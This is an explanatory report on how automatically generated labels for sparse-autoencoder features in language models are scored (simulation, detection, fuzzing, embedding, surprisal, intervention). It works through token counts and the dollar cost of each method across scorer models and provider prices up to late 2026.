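# The cost of scoring millions of automated feature labels, and the choice of scorer model

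## What are feature labels, and how are they scored?

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one internal component of a language model responds to. A typical label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these labels to search a model for concepts, monitor it while it runs and find parts worth altering. A single model can have millions of these components, far too many for people to read through, so researchers use other language models to write the labels. Those models make mistakes, so researchers score each label by testing how well another model can use it to predict when the component will be active.

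### Features and dictionaries

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each position in this list is a neuron, and neurons are the obvious units to label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, where the maximum is 1.

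Some neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short label fits. They suggest that this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

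A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those combinations. Given an activation list $x$ of length $n$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first half, the encoder, produces a new list $f(x)$ with many more entries than $x$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain. Training penalises the rebuilding error and also the number of non-zero entries, so that typically a few dozen out of many thousands are active on any one token. A feature is one entry of $f(x)$ together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$: the column is a direction among the activations, and the entry is the strength with which the feature fires. The full set of features is the dictionary. (Some papers write "latent" for feature.)

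*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features for Google's Gemma 2 models. The suite has SAEs at three sites in every layer. The 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers, so 126 sites, and one SAE with 131,072 features at each site gives about 16.5 million features. Most of the rest come from smaller SAEs at the same sites, SAEs for the 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model, and a handful of SAEs with a million features each. Lieberum and colleagues point out that many of the features probably overlap, but a pipeline that labels features one at a time still processes the duplicates. The successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is larger, with dictionaries of up to 256,000 features at every layer of five Gemma 3 models and a million at selected layers.

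### From text to label to score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the pipeline that much later work builds on. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call the pipeline's software library, Delphi, "the current standard" for labelling SAE features.

Labeling starts with running text through the subject model, the model whose features need labels. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, split into stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. Some features rarely fired. In the 131,072-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 percent never fired on this text, so there was nothing to base a label on.

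The explainer, the language model that writes the label, then receives 40 contexts. Each is a snippet of 32 tokens in which the feature fires, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their strengths listed underneath. The choice of contexts affects the label a good deal. For one feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta) wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things when it was shown the strongest activations. When it was shown contexts from the whole range of strengths, it wrote a wider label that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The wider label scored 0.93 on detection, a test described below, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

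The scorer then gets the label and a set of contexts, without the activations. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* documents that Delphi splits each feature's contexts into one set for writing labels and another for testing them. The label is therefore the scorer's only source of information about the feature. The same model can write and score labels, as Llama 70B often did. The explainer writes one line per feature, while the scorer has to answer for every context, or even every token, so scoring can cost many times as much as labelling.

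A label's score also depends on how well the scorer can apply the wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers write labels by hand. For one feature, a researcher's label listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 percent on detection. Delphi's label for the same feature mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5 percent.

### Simulation

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer is given a label and a context split into tokens. For example, it might be given the football label from the opening and a context about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski. It then rates each token from 0 to 10 on how strongly the feature should fire there. It can produce these ratings one token at a time or, if the provider exposes log-probabilities, all in a single pass.

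The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p$ and the true activations $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the predicted and true activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose the tokens are "Patriots", "tight", "end", "Rob" and "Gronkowski", with true activations of 0, 6, 9, 0 and 0. A scorer that predicts 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0 gets 0.97, because the pattern is right even though the sizes are off. A scorer that also applies the label to players' names and predicts 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10 gets 0.40. Bricken and colleagues used Spearman correlation, a variant that compares only the rank order of the numbers, over 540 token predictions per feature.

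Simulation can give a high score to a label that is too broad, as EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, described in a July 2024 post. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would have high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all the activations, but low precision, meaning that the feature doesn't fire on much of what it catches. Simulation usually draws heavily on contexts where the feature does fire, and in those contexts the predictions of a scorer that marks every "stop" will still correlate well with the feature's real activations.

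### Detection and fuzzing

A feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting its activation is mostly a matter of predicting whether it fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier.

In detection, the scorer is given the label and five whole contexts in shuffled order, and returns a list of five digits, with 1 for each context in which it predicts the feature will fire. The prompt includes worked examples, one of which uses the football label. Its contexts are the Gronkowski snippet, a line about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*, a snippet about a defensive end at a media day, a notice about advertising on videos, and a run of offensive linemen. The answer given is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Defensive end is also a football position, so a scorer with only the label might well mark the third context 1. In a real test, that mismatch would lower the label's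 score.

Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. The scorer again sees the label and five contexts, but now some tokens in each context are marked, and it returns 1 for a context only if every marked token fits the label. In the football example, the Gronkowski snippet has "tight end" marked and gets a 1. The defensive-end snippet has "defensive" and the stray words "to the" marked and gets a 0. EleutherAI made the wrong versions by taking contexts in which the feature fires and marking randomly chosen tokens on which it doesn't.

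The same label can score very differently on different tests. Paulo and colleagues report a feature labelled, roughly, as verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is", but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs also appear in many kinds of sentences where the feature doesn't activate. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked link is much easier than working out which part of the address activates the feature.

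Both methods are scored by accuracy, the share of right answers, which can depend on the mix of contexts. EleutherAI ran detection with 50 activating contexts and 20 non-activating ones per feature. A scorer that always answers 1 gets 50 of 70 right, or 71 percent, without using the label. Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven mix by averaging the success rates on the two groups, so the same scorer gets (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 percent. A scorer that is right on 40 of the 50 and 15 of the 20 gets (80 + 75) / 2 = 77.5 percent. When the groups are the same size, such as the 100 and 100 that Paulo and colleagues used to compare labelling methods, plain and balanced accuracy are equal.

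### Embedding and surprisal scoring

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the contexts into vectors, then ranks the contexts by how close their vectors are to the label's. The model doesn't generate an answer, and one with 400 million parameters is enough.

Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts a context when the feature's label precedes it than when a dummy label does. A good label should improve predictions more on activating contexts than on non-activating ones.

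These methods give each context a number instead of a yes or no, so they need a different metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly drawn activating context gets a higher number than a randomly drawn non-activating one. For example, if two activating contexts get 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-activating contexts get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the activating context has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

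Scores on these scales do not translate into one another. Paulo and colleagues measured the following medians, the simulation figures on only 100 features:

| Method | Scale | Random label | Label by Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pearson correlation, −1 to 1 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Fuzzing | Accuracy, 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Detection | Accuracy, 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Embedding | AUROC, 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

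A simulation score of 0.29 is therefore ordinary, while a detection score of 0.55 is hardly better than a randomly chosen label would get.

### Intervention scoring

The tests described so far measure when a feature fires, but not how it affects the model's output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested both in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL, and found that even the most confident labels had little or no causal efficacy. Some features can be understood only by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model towards words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the text triggers it. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimated that about 15 percent of the features they looked at were of this kind.

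For intervention scoring, the experimenter strengthens the feature while the subject model writes a short continuation, and collects another continuation with the feature left alone. The scorer sees each text followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the probability it gives to the label as that something is the raw result. If the football feature drives output, the altered text should drift towards tight ends and linemen, and the label becomes easier to guess. With $z$ for the label, the score is

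$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{unaltered text})\big]$$

If the alteration raises the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, a factor of 20, then $S$ is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. A score of zero means the alteration made the label no easier to guess. $S$ has no fixed maximum, and a strong enough alteration makes almost any feature look interpretable, so scores are comparable only at equal strength. For this test, Paulo and colleagues had the explainer write new labels from the tokens that the feature made more likely.

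### How model use is priced

Companies that offer models through an API charge for these tests by the token. Input tokens make up the prompt, which contains the instructions, worked examples, label and contexts, and output tokens make up the model's response. The total cost is input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price, with a discount when the provider can reuse the unchanged opening of a prompt.

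In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, and OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. All three models charge five times as much per token for output as for input, but a detection prompt is hundreds of tokens long and the answer is a list of five digits, so input makes up most of the bill.

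Each scoring prompt costs little, but the total adds up across a suite of dictionaries. A prompt with 1,000 input tokens and 10 output tokens costs about a hundredth of a cent on Haiku 5.5 and 0.42 cents on Opus 5.5. Running one such prompt for each of 30 million features costs roughly $3,150 on Haiku 5.5 and $126,000 on Opus 5.5. A score based on 100 contexts, at five per prompt, takes 20 prompts per feature.

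The alternative is to run an open-weight model on one's own or rented hardware. The cost is then measured in GPU hours (one hour of one graphics processor) and depends on how quickly the model processes prompts. EleutherAI timed a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on a single Nvidia RTX A6000. A prompt to judge five contexts by detection or fuzzing took 4.3 seconds, which is about 840 prompts an hour if they run one after another. Running many prompts at once increases the number completed per hour and lowers the price per feature.

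## What does it cost to score one feature, in tokens and dollars?

The cost of scoring a feature depends on two token counts and two prices. Suppose the scorer reads $n_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $n_{\text{out}}$ tokens per feature, and the provider charges $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ dollars per million tokens. The cost of one feature in dollars is then

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

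The cost in dollars of scoring a million features is the number of tokens per feature times the price per million tokens. A method that reads 17,000 tokens per feature costs $17,000 per million features at $1 per million tokens, and $1,700 at $0.10.

### The bill for 100 contexts

Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to score one feature on 100 contexts. They priced the counts for two scorers, Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the results per 100,000 features. Converted to cents per feature and dollars per million features, their figures are:

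| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Llama 70B, cents per feature | Llama 70B, $ per million | Sonnet 3.5, cents per feature | Sonnet 3.5, $ per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 0.59 | 5,880 | 5.5 | 55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 0.68 | 6,760 | 6.2 | 62,000 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3.6 | 36,000 | 31.5 | 315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18.7 | 187,000 | 219.1 | 2,191,000 |

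All-at-once simulation reads the predictions from log-probabilities, so the scorer writes almost nothing. In token-by-token simulation the scorer has to write its predictions out.

The rows are enough to work out the prices per token. In token-by-token simulation of 100,000 features, the scorer reads 49.69 billion tokens and writes 4.67 billion. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, input costs $149,070 and output costs $70,050. The total is $219,120, close to the $219,100 that Paulo and colleagues report. The same prices reproduce the other three Sonnet figures. The Llama figures fit prices of about $0.34 per million input tokens and $0.39 per million output tokens.

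Detection uses 170 input tokens to score each 32-token context. Each of its 20 prompts contains five contexts and runs to about 850 tokens. About 595 of those are instructions and worked examples that stay the same from prompt to prompt, and the other 255 are the label, the headings and the five contexts. Simulation uses about 1,050 input tokens per context when done all at once and nearly 5,000 when done token by token, where 91 percent of the input is repeated. Paulo and colleagues priced the repeated tokens at the full rate, so their figures are what a researcher would pay with no caching discount.

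They describe writing output tokens as the bottleneck in scoring. That is a fair description of the time scoring takes, since a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token after another. It describes the dollar cost less well, because on Sonnet, input accounts for 93 percent of the cost of detection and 68 percent of the cost of token-by-token simulation. Even if output were free, token-by-token simulation would cost 29 times as much as detection because of the length of its prompts.

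Paulo and colleagues say that fuzzing and detection are at least 5 times cheaper than all-at-once simulation, and that token-by-token simulation costs 30 times as much as either. The factor of 30 approximates the ratios for Llama, which are 28 for fuzzing and 32 for detection. On Sonnet they are 35 and 40. The ratios are higher on Sonnet because its output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, while Llama's two prices were nearly equal, and token-by-token simulation is the only one of the four methods that produces much output.

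Paulo and colleagues also suggest comparing detection or fuzzing on Llama with simulation on Sonnet. Llama and Sonnet gave similar detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels, so there was little reason to pay for Sonnet on those tasks. In simulation, Sonnet's median score was 0.33 and Llama's was 0.29, which suggests that the harder task benefits from a stronger model. All-at-once simulation on Sonnet costs 54 times as much as detection on Llama. But all-at-once simulation needs log-probabilities for the prompt tokens, and Paulo and colleagues note that providers of the leading closed models did not return them. Outside researchers therefore could not run it on Sonnet, even at the estimated price of $315,000. They could only use token-by-token simulation, which costs $2.19 per feature, more than 370 times as much as detection on Llama.

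Paulo and colleagues compared simulation with the other scores on 800 features for Llama but only 100 for Sonnet, citing the high cost. If they simulated the same 200 contexts per feature as for the other methods, 100 features would have cost about $440 at their listed rates, and a million would have cost $4.4 million.

### How many contexts?

The costs scale with the number of contexts, and researchers rarely use the same number for every method. Simulation studies tend to use few because each context is expensive to simulate. For instance, Bricken and colleagues used 540 token predictions per feature, or about 17 contexts of 32 tokens. All-at-once simulation of 17 contexts would take about 17,800 input tokens, while detection on 100 contexts takes 17,000. So a fixed budget per feature would cover about six times as many contexts with detection.

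Detection and fuzzing studies can use more than 100 contexts per feature. Paulo and colleagues used 200 in their comparison of labelling methods. They also recommend using more than one scoring method where possible, because the methods fail in different ways. At the paper's prices, detection and fuzzing on 200 contexts each would together cost 2.5 cents per feature on Llama, or about $25,300 per million features. Detection alone on 100 contexts costs $5,880 per million, less than a quarter as much.

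### The 2024 figures

In July 2024, EleutherAI published a much lower figure for an earlier version of the same pipeline. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the scorer, detection or fuzzing cost $125 per million features and simulation cost $4,700. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the costs were $2,540 and $96,000. The $125 figure looks like a 47-fold saving over the $5,880 for detection on Llama.

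Most of that difference comes from the sample size. EleutherAI's figures cover five contexts per feature, which fit in one detection prompt with 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens. A score based on 100 contexts needs 20 such prompts. Most of the rest comes from price, since GPT-4o mini's input price was less than half of Llama's. *OpenAI API Pricing*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's price list, lists GPT-4o mini at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output.

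At those prices, and with EleutherAI's figures scaled up to 100 contexts, the two sets of counts agree well:

| Method, GPT-4o mini | 2024 figure, 5 contexts | 2024 figure scaled to 100 contexts | Paulo and colleagues' token counts, 100 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $125 | $2,500 | $2,690 |
| Fuzzing | $125 | $2,500 | $3,090 |
| Simulation, token by token | $4,700 | $94,000 | $102,600 |

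The match also shows that EleutherAI measured token-by-token simulation. Its scorer read 24,075 tokens and wrote 1,598 for five contexts, or 4,815 and 320 per context, which is close to the token-by-token row and far from the all-at-once row. The $4,700 figure, 38 times the $125 one, is therefore for the most expensive way of running simulation.

On the single GPU that EleutherAI used for timing, detection or fuzzing took 4.3 seconds for five contexts and simulation took 74. At that rate, 100 contexts would take 86 seconds per feature by detection or fuzzing and almost 25 minutes by simulation. If the prompts ran strictly one after another, a million features would take about 24,000 GPU hours by detection and 410,000 by simulation. Simulation took 17 times as long, which is a smaller gap than the one in dollars, even though EleutherAI attributed part of the delay to an extra tool it used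 to force valid output in simulation. The software kept the repeated opening of each prompt in memory, which helps simulation most because its prompts have the most repeated text.

### The $1,300 headline

In its post, EleutherAI estimates that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

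Based on the post's own tables, the headline Sonnet figure seems to cover one label and one five-context score per feature. Per million features, writing labels with Sonnet cost $3,400, and a five-context detection or fuzzing score cost $2,540. For 1.5 million features, one label and one score each would cost $8,910, which is within 5 percent of the headline figure. Labels alone would cost $5,100, and labels with both a detection and a fuzzing score would cost $12,720.

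The post has no cost table for Llama 3.1, but the same reading gives a plausible price. Labeling a feature and scoring it once takes about 1,780 tokens, so 1.5 million features take 2.7 billion tokens. At a total cost of $1,300, that is about $0.49 per million tokens.

EleutherAI scored each feature on 70 contexts in its own experiments, far more than five. At the same price per token, generating labels for the 1.5 million features and scoring them by detection on 70 contexts each would cost about $8,800. Adding fuzzing on another 70 would bring the total to about $16,900. The headline figure of $200,000 for earlier methods is harder to reproduce. Generating labels and scoring them by simulation on five contexts with Sonnet comes to $149,000, about a quarter less.

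Simulation is far more expensive than detection under any of these readings. But with a budget of $1,300 for a dictionary of this size, each score is based on five contexts, so accuracy can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent.

### Writing a label and scoring it

Labelling also looks more expensive than scoring in EleutherAI's tables, at $160 per million features for labels on GPT-4o mini and $125 for scores. This again results from using only five contexts, since each additional context adds only to the cost of scoring.

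The $160 was for a prompt of 963 tokens, shorter than the prompts Paulo and colleagues describe. Their explainer reads 40 contexts of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens before any instructions. For a million features, those contexts alone would cost about $190 on GPT-4o mini, or $435 at the $0.34 per million tokens that fits the paper's Llama figures.

A fuller estimate includes the fixed part of the prompt, which was 397 tokens in EleutherAI's version, and the list of activation strengths under each context. If that list averages 15 tokens, the prompt comes to about 2,300 tokens, and the label adds about 30 tokens of output. Labelling a million features would then cost about $360 on GPT-4o mini and $790 on Llama 70B at the paper's prices. Features that fire on many tokens in each context would cost more to label because their lists are longer.

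Scoring a feature still costs much more than labelling it. At 170 input tokens per context, detection becomes more expensive than labelling at about 14 contexts. With 100 contexts, detection costs between seven and eight times as much as the label, and detection and fuzzing together cost 16 times as much. Token-by-token simulation costs more than 200 times as much. Using a better explainer therefore adds little to the total. Doubling the explainer's price while keeping the same scorer raises the combined cost of labelling and detection by only about 12 percent.

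### Embedding and surprisal

Embedding scoring is the cheapest method that Paulo and colleagues tested. It needs no worked examples, so scoring a feature on 100 contexts takes only about 4,000 input tokens. At $0.13 per million tokens, that is $52 per 100,000 features, which they round to $50. Scoring a million features costs about $520, one eleventh of the price of detection on Llama.

*OpenAI API Pricing* lists the same $0.13 per million tokens for OpenAI's larger embedding model and $0.02 for the smaller one. At the lower price, scoring a million features would cost $80. A model's computation per token grows roughly with its number of parameters, so the 400-million-parameter model that Paulo and colleagues used needs about 700 times less computation to read 4,000 tokens than a 70-billion-parameter model needs to read 17,000. The saving can therefore be much larger on a researcher's own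 machines than the API prices suggest.

Embedding scoring costs even less when a researcher rewrites a label and scores it again. The vector for a context doesn't depend on the label, so the researcher has to process only the new label, which is a few dozen tokens long, and compare it with the stored vectors. Detection requires running all 20 prompts again for each new label. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores for iterating quickly on labels and for separating clearly bad labels from good ones.

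The paper gives no price for surprisal scoring, but it describes the prompt well enough for a rough estimate. The scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, processes every context twice, once after the feature's label and once after the dummy label "Various unrelated sentences". Each pass begins with a set of worked examples, and those printed in the paper total about 330 tokens. With the label and the context, each pass takes around 400 tokens, so scoring a feature on 100 contexts takes about 80,000. This is close to the total for all-at-once simulation, and at the paper's Llama price it would cost about $27,000 per million features.

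Nearly all of those tokens are repeats. If the software processes each opening once and reuses it, about 7,000 tokens remain, and the cost falls to about $2,400 per million features. Surprisal scoring can therefore cost several times as much as detection or less than half as much, depending on whether the software reuses the openings. Like all-at-once simulation, surprisal scoring needs log-probabilities for text in the prompt, so it suits open models on hardware that the researcher controls.

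### Prices in late 2026

The token counts still apply to newer scorers, apart from some differences in how models split text, but prices have changed a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI listed its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for that model. At the low end, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5.

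Prices for open models depend on the company that hosts them. Groq's *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service* lists Llama 3.1 8B at $0.05 and $0.08, and *Groq LLM API Cost Calculator*, an independent price tracker, showed the same input price in July 2026. For the scorer that Paulo and colleagues used most, DeepInfra's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-Turbo* gives prices of $0.10 and $0.28. The cost of scoring a million features on 100 contexts each is then:

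| Method | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Llama 3.1 70B, DeepInfra | Llama 3.1 8B, Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $145,600 | $1,820 | $1,770 | $870 |
| Fuzzing | $166,800 | $2,080 | $2,030 | $1,000 |
| Simulation, all at once | $839,400 | $10,500 | $10,500 | $5,250 |
| Simulation, token by token | $5,843,000 | $73,000 | $62,800 | $28,600 |

The all-at-once figures for the two OpenAI models apply only if the provider returns log-probabilities for the prompt. Detection costs 14.6 cents per feature on Astra, 0.18 cents on Luna and 0.09 cents on Llama 8B.

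The choice of scorer now affects the bill more than the choice of method. In the paper, detection on Sonnet cost about nine times as much as on Llama 70B. In late 2026, detection on Astra costs 167 times as much as on Llama 8B. Switching from detection to token-by-token simulation on the same model raises the cost 33- to 40-fold. Token-by-token simulation on Llama 8B therefore costs a fifth as much as detection on Astra.

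A small open model can cost more than a larger, stronger scorer, depending on the host. DigitalOcean charges $0.198 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, for both input and output. At that price, detection costs about $3,400 per million features, nearly four times as much as with the same model at Groq and almost twice as much as with Llama 70B at DeepInfra.

Scoring a dictionary is rarely urgent, and providers charge less for work that can wait. Groq takes 50 percent off jobs that may take between a day and a week, which would lower the price of detection on Llama 8B to about $435 per million features. OpenAI takes 40 percent off eligible background requests on Luna and Astra with an eight-hour window, which would lower the price of detection on Luna to about $1,090.

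Reasoning can raise the cost. Many newer models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and providers bill for them. Google includes thinking tokens in the output price of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Detection on that model costs $4,610 per million features if the scorer writes only its list of digits. With 200 tokens of thinking before each of the 20 answers, the cost rises to $10,610. The same thinking would add $160,000 on Astra, more than the original bill. The low price of detection depends on short answers, so a researcher using a newer model should check whether reasoning is switched off.

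### What falling prices change

The cost of detection on Llama 3.1 70B fell 3.3-fold, from $5,880 per million features at the paper's prices to $1,770 at DeepInfra's. Switching to a newer, cheaper scorer can save much more. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Luna would cut the cost 30-fold, from $55,000 to $1,820. But a researcher who changes the scorer must check that the new one applies labels as well as the old one.

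With Anthropic's small models, how far the cost of detection has fallen depends on which older model is the starting point. In October 2025, Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which would make detection cost $18,200 per million features. A year later, it costs $1,820 on Haiku 5.5, a tenfold fall. But the older Claude Haiku 3 was still on sale in 2025 at $0.25 and $1.25, which would make detection cost $4,550. For a researcher who had found Haiku 3 good enough, the cost would have fallen only 2.5-fold.

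If a provider cuts its input and output prices by the same factor, every method becomes cheaper by that factor and the ratios between them stay the same. They depend on the token counts and on $r$, the output price divided by the input price. For token-by-token simulation and detection, the ratio is

$$\frac{C_{\text{token by token}}}{C_{\text{detection}}} = \frac{496.9 + 46.7\,r}{17.0 + 0.24\,r}$$

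Simulation costs about 32 times as much as detection when input and output tokens have the same price. The ratio rises to 40 when output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as on Astra, Luna and the old Sonnet. On Llama 70B, the input price fell by about 70 percent and the output price by less than 30 percent, so the ratio rose from 32 to 35.5. Thinking tokens can lower the ratio. If the detection scorer on Luna writes 200 thinking tokens per prompt and the simulation scorer writes none, the ratio falls from 40 to 19.

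The dollar gap between simulation and detection shrinks as prices fall, which can matter more than the ratio to someone with a fixed budget. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring a million features with token-by-token simulation cost over $2.1 million more than with detection. On Luna, it costs about $71,000 more. All-at-once simulation on Llama 8B now costs $5,250, which is less than Paulo and colleagues' figure for detection on Llama 70B.

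## How much does reading log-probabilities save?

At the prices Paulo and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 70B, all-at-once simulation costs about a fifth as much as token-by-token simulation. The cheaper method depends on log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token. A probability of 50 percent, for example, has a log-probability of about −0.69. The model computes these probabilities at every position in a text, but text generation uses only those after the last token. All-at-once simulation also uses the probabilities at positions inside the prompt, so it gets a prediction for every token of a context without the scorer generating any text.

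### A prompt full of placeholders

Bills and colleagues begin their prompt by briefly explaining that each neuron responds to some particular thing in a document, that activations run from 0 to 10, and that most will be 0. They then give three worked examples, with labels for verbs ending in "ing", medical conditions, and phrases about community. Each example has two snippets, listed one token per line, with a tab and the activation after each token.

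The numbers in these lists are rescaled activations. In the verb example, the strongest raw activation is 4.24, which becomes 10. A raw activation of 0.44 becomes 1, and negative values become 0.

Each list can begin with "unknown" in place of the activations and switch to real numbers partway through. The numbers start at the eleventh token in one verb snippet, at the fourth in the other, and at the first in one of the community snippets. Given these examples, the scorer should assign some probability to a number after any tab, even when every line so far has said "unknown".

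The last list in the prompt is the context to be scored, under the new label, with "unknown" on every line. The software asks the provider for no new text, only for the 15 most likely tokens at each position of the prompt. At each placeholder it keeps the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10, discards the rest and takes the average. If $p_i(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ at the placeholder for token $i$, the predicted activation is

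$$\hat a_i = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_i(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_i(k)}$$

The division is needed because "unknown" usually gets some of the probability. Without it, a token where the scorer assigned high probability to another "unknown" would get a low prediction regardless of the label. A model trained specifically for simulation doesn't need the placeholders.

### Five tokens worked through

Take the football label again, with the tokens "Patriots", "tight", "end", "Rob" and "Gronkowski" and true activations of 0, 6, 9, 0 and 0. Suppose that at the placeholder after "tight" the scorer gives 60 percent to "unknown", 20 percent to 0, 4 percent to 6, 12 percent to 8 and 4 percent to 10. The numbers share 40 percent, so the prediction is (6 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.12 + 10 × 0.04) / 0.40 = 4.0. With invented probabilities for the other tokens, the whole context looks like this:

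| Token | True activation | Probabilities among the numbers | Expected value | Most likely number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots | 0 | 0: 90%, 2: 10% | 0.2 | 0 |
| tight | 6 | 0: 50%, 6: 10%, 8: 30%, 10: 10% | 4.0 | 0 |
| end | 9 | 0: 5%, 8: 25%, 9: 30%, 10: 40% | 8.7 | 10 |
| Rob | 0 | 0: 80%, 1: 10%, 3: 10% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gronkowski | 0 | 0: 70%, 2: 10%, 5: 20% | 1.2 | 0 |

The expected values correlate with the true activations at 0.97, and the most likely numbers at 0.79. Almost all of the difference comes from "tight". The scorer has not yet read "end" when it scores that token, and 0 is the most likely number, but half of the probability is on higher numbers and the expected value includes it. This matters because features are inactive on most tokens. A scorer that outputs only one number per token will often output 0 throughout, and a constant prediction cannot correlate with the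 true activations.

### Two procedures with one name

The code that OpenAI released with its neuron labels includes two slower ways to simulate activations. One sends a separate prompt for every token, so a context of 32 tokens takes 32 prompts. Each prompt contains the label and the text up to that token, and the scorer predicts the activation of the last token only. It answers with a single token, and the software computes the expected value from the probabilities of the possible answers.

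In the other method, which doesn't use log-probabilities, the scorer reads the whole context as a list with the activations left blank, then writes the list out again with the blanks filled in. Each prediction is a single whole number, with no information about how likely other values were.

OpenAI's code uses "token by token" for the procedure with one prompt per token, but in the cost table of Paulo and colleagues the term seems to mean the written list. Their token-by-token scorer writes 46,700 tokens for 100 contexts, or 467 per context, whereas one prompt per token would need only 32. The variable part of each prompt is about 459 tokens, nearly the same as the scorer's output, as one would expect if the scorer copies a list and fills it in. Both figures come to between 14 and 15 tokens for each token of the context, which fits a format that wraps every entry in field names and punctuation.

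This mistake is easy to make because EleutherAI built Delphi's simulation scorer by modifying OpenAI's code. Single-token prompts would also be expensive. If each were about as long as an all-at-once prompt, or some 1,050 tokens, one context would take 33,600 input tokens and 100 contexts would take 3.36 million. At the paper's Llama prices, scoring a million features would cost about $1.1 million, six times the published token-by-token figure and more than 30 times the all-at-once figure.

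### Where the five-fold saving comes from

Reading log-probabilities cuts the cost of scoring a feature with Llama 70B from 18.7 cents to 3.6 cents, a factor of 5.2, based on Paulo and colleagues' counts. The factor would be 7 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, where output costs more relative to input.

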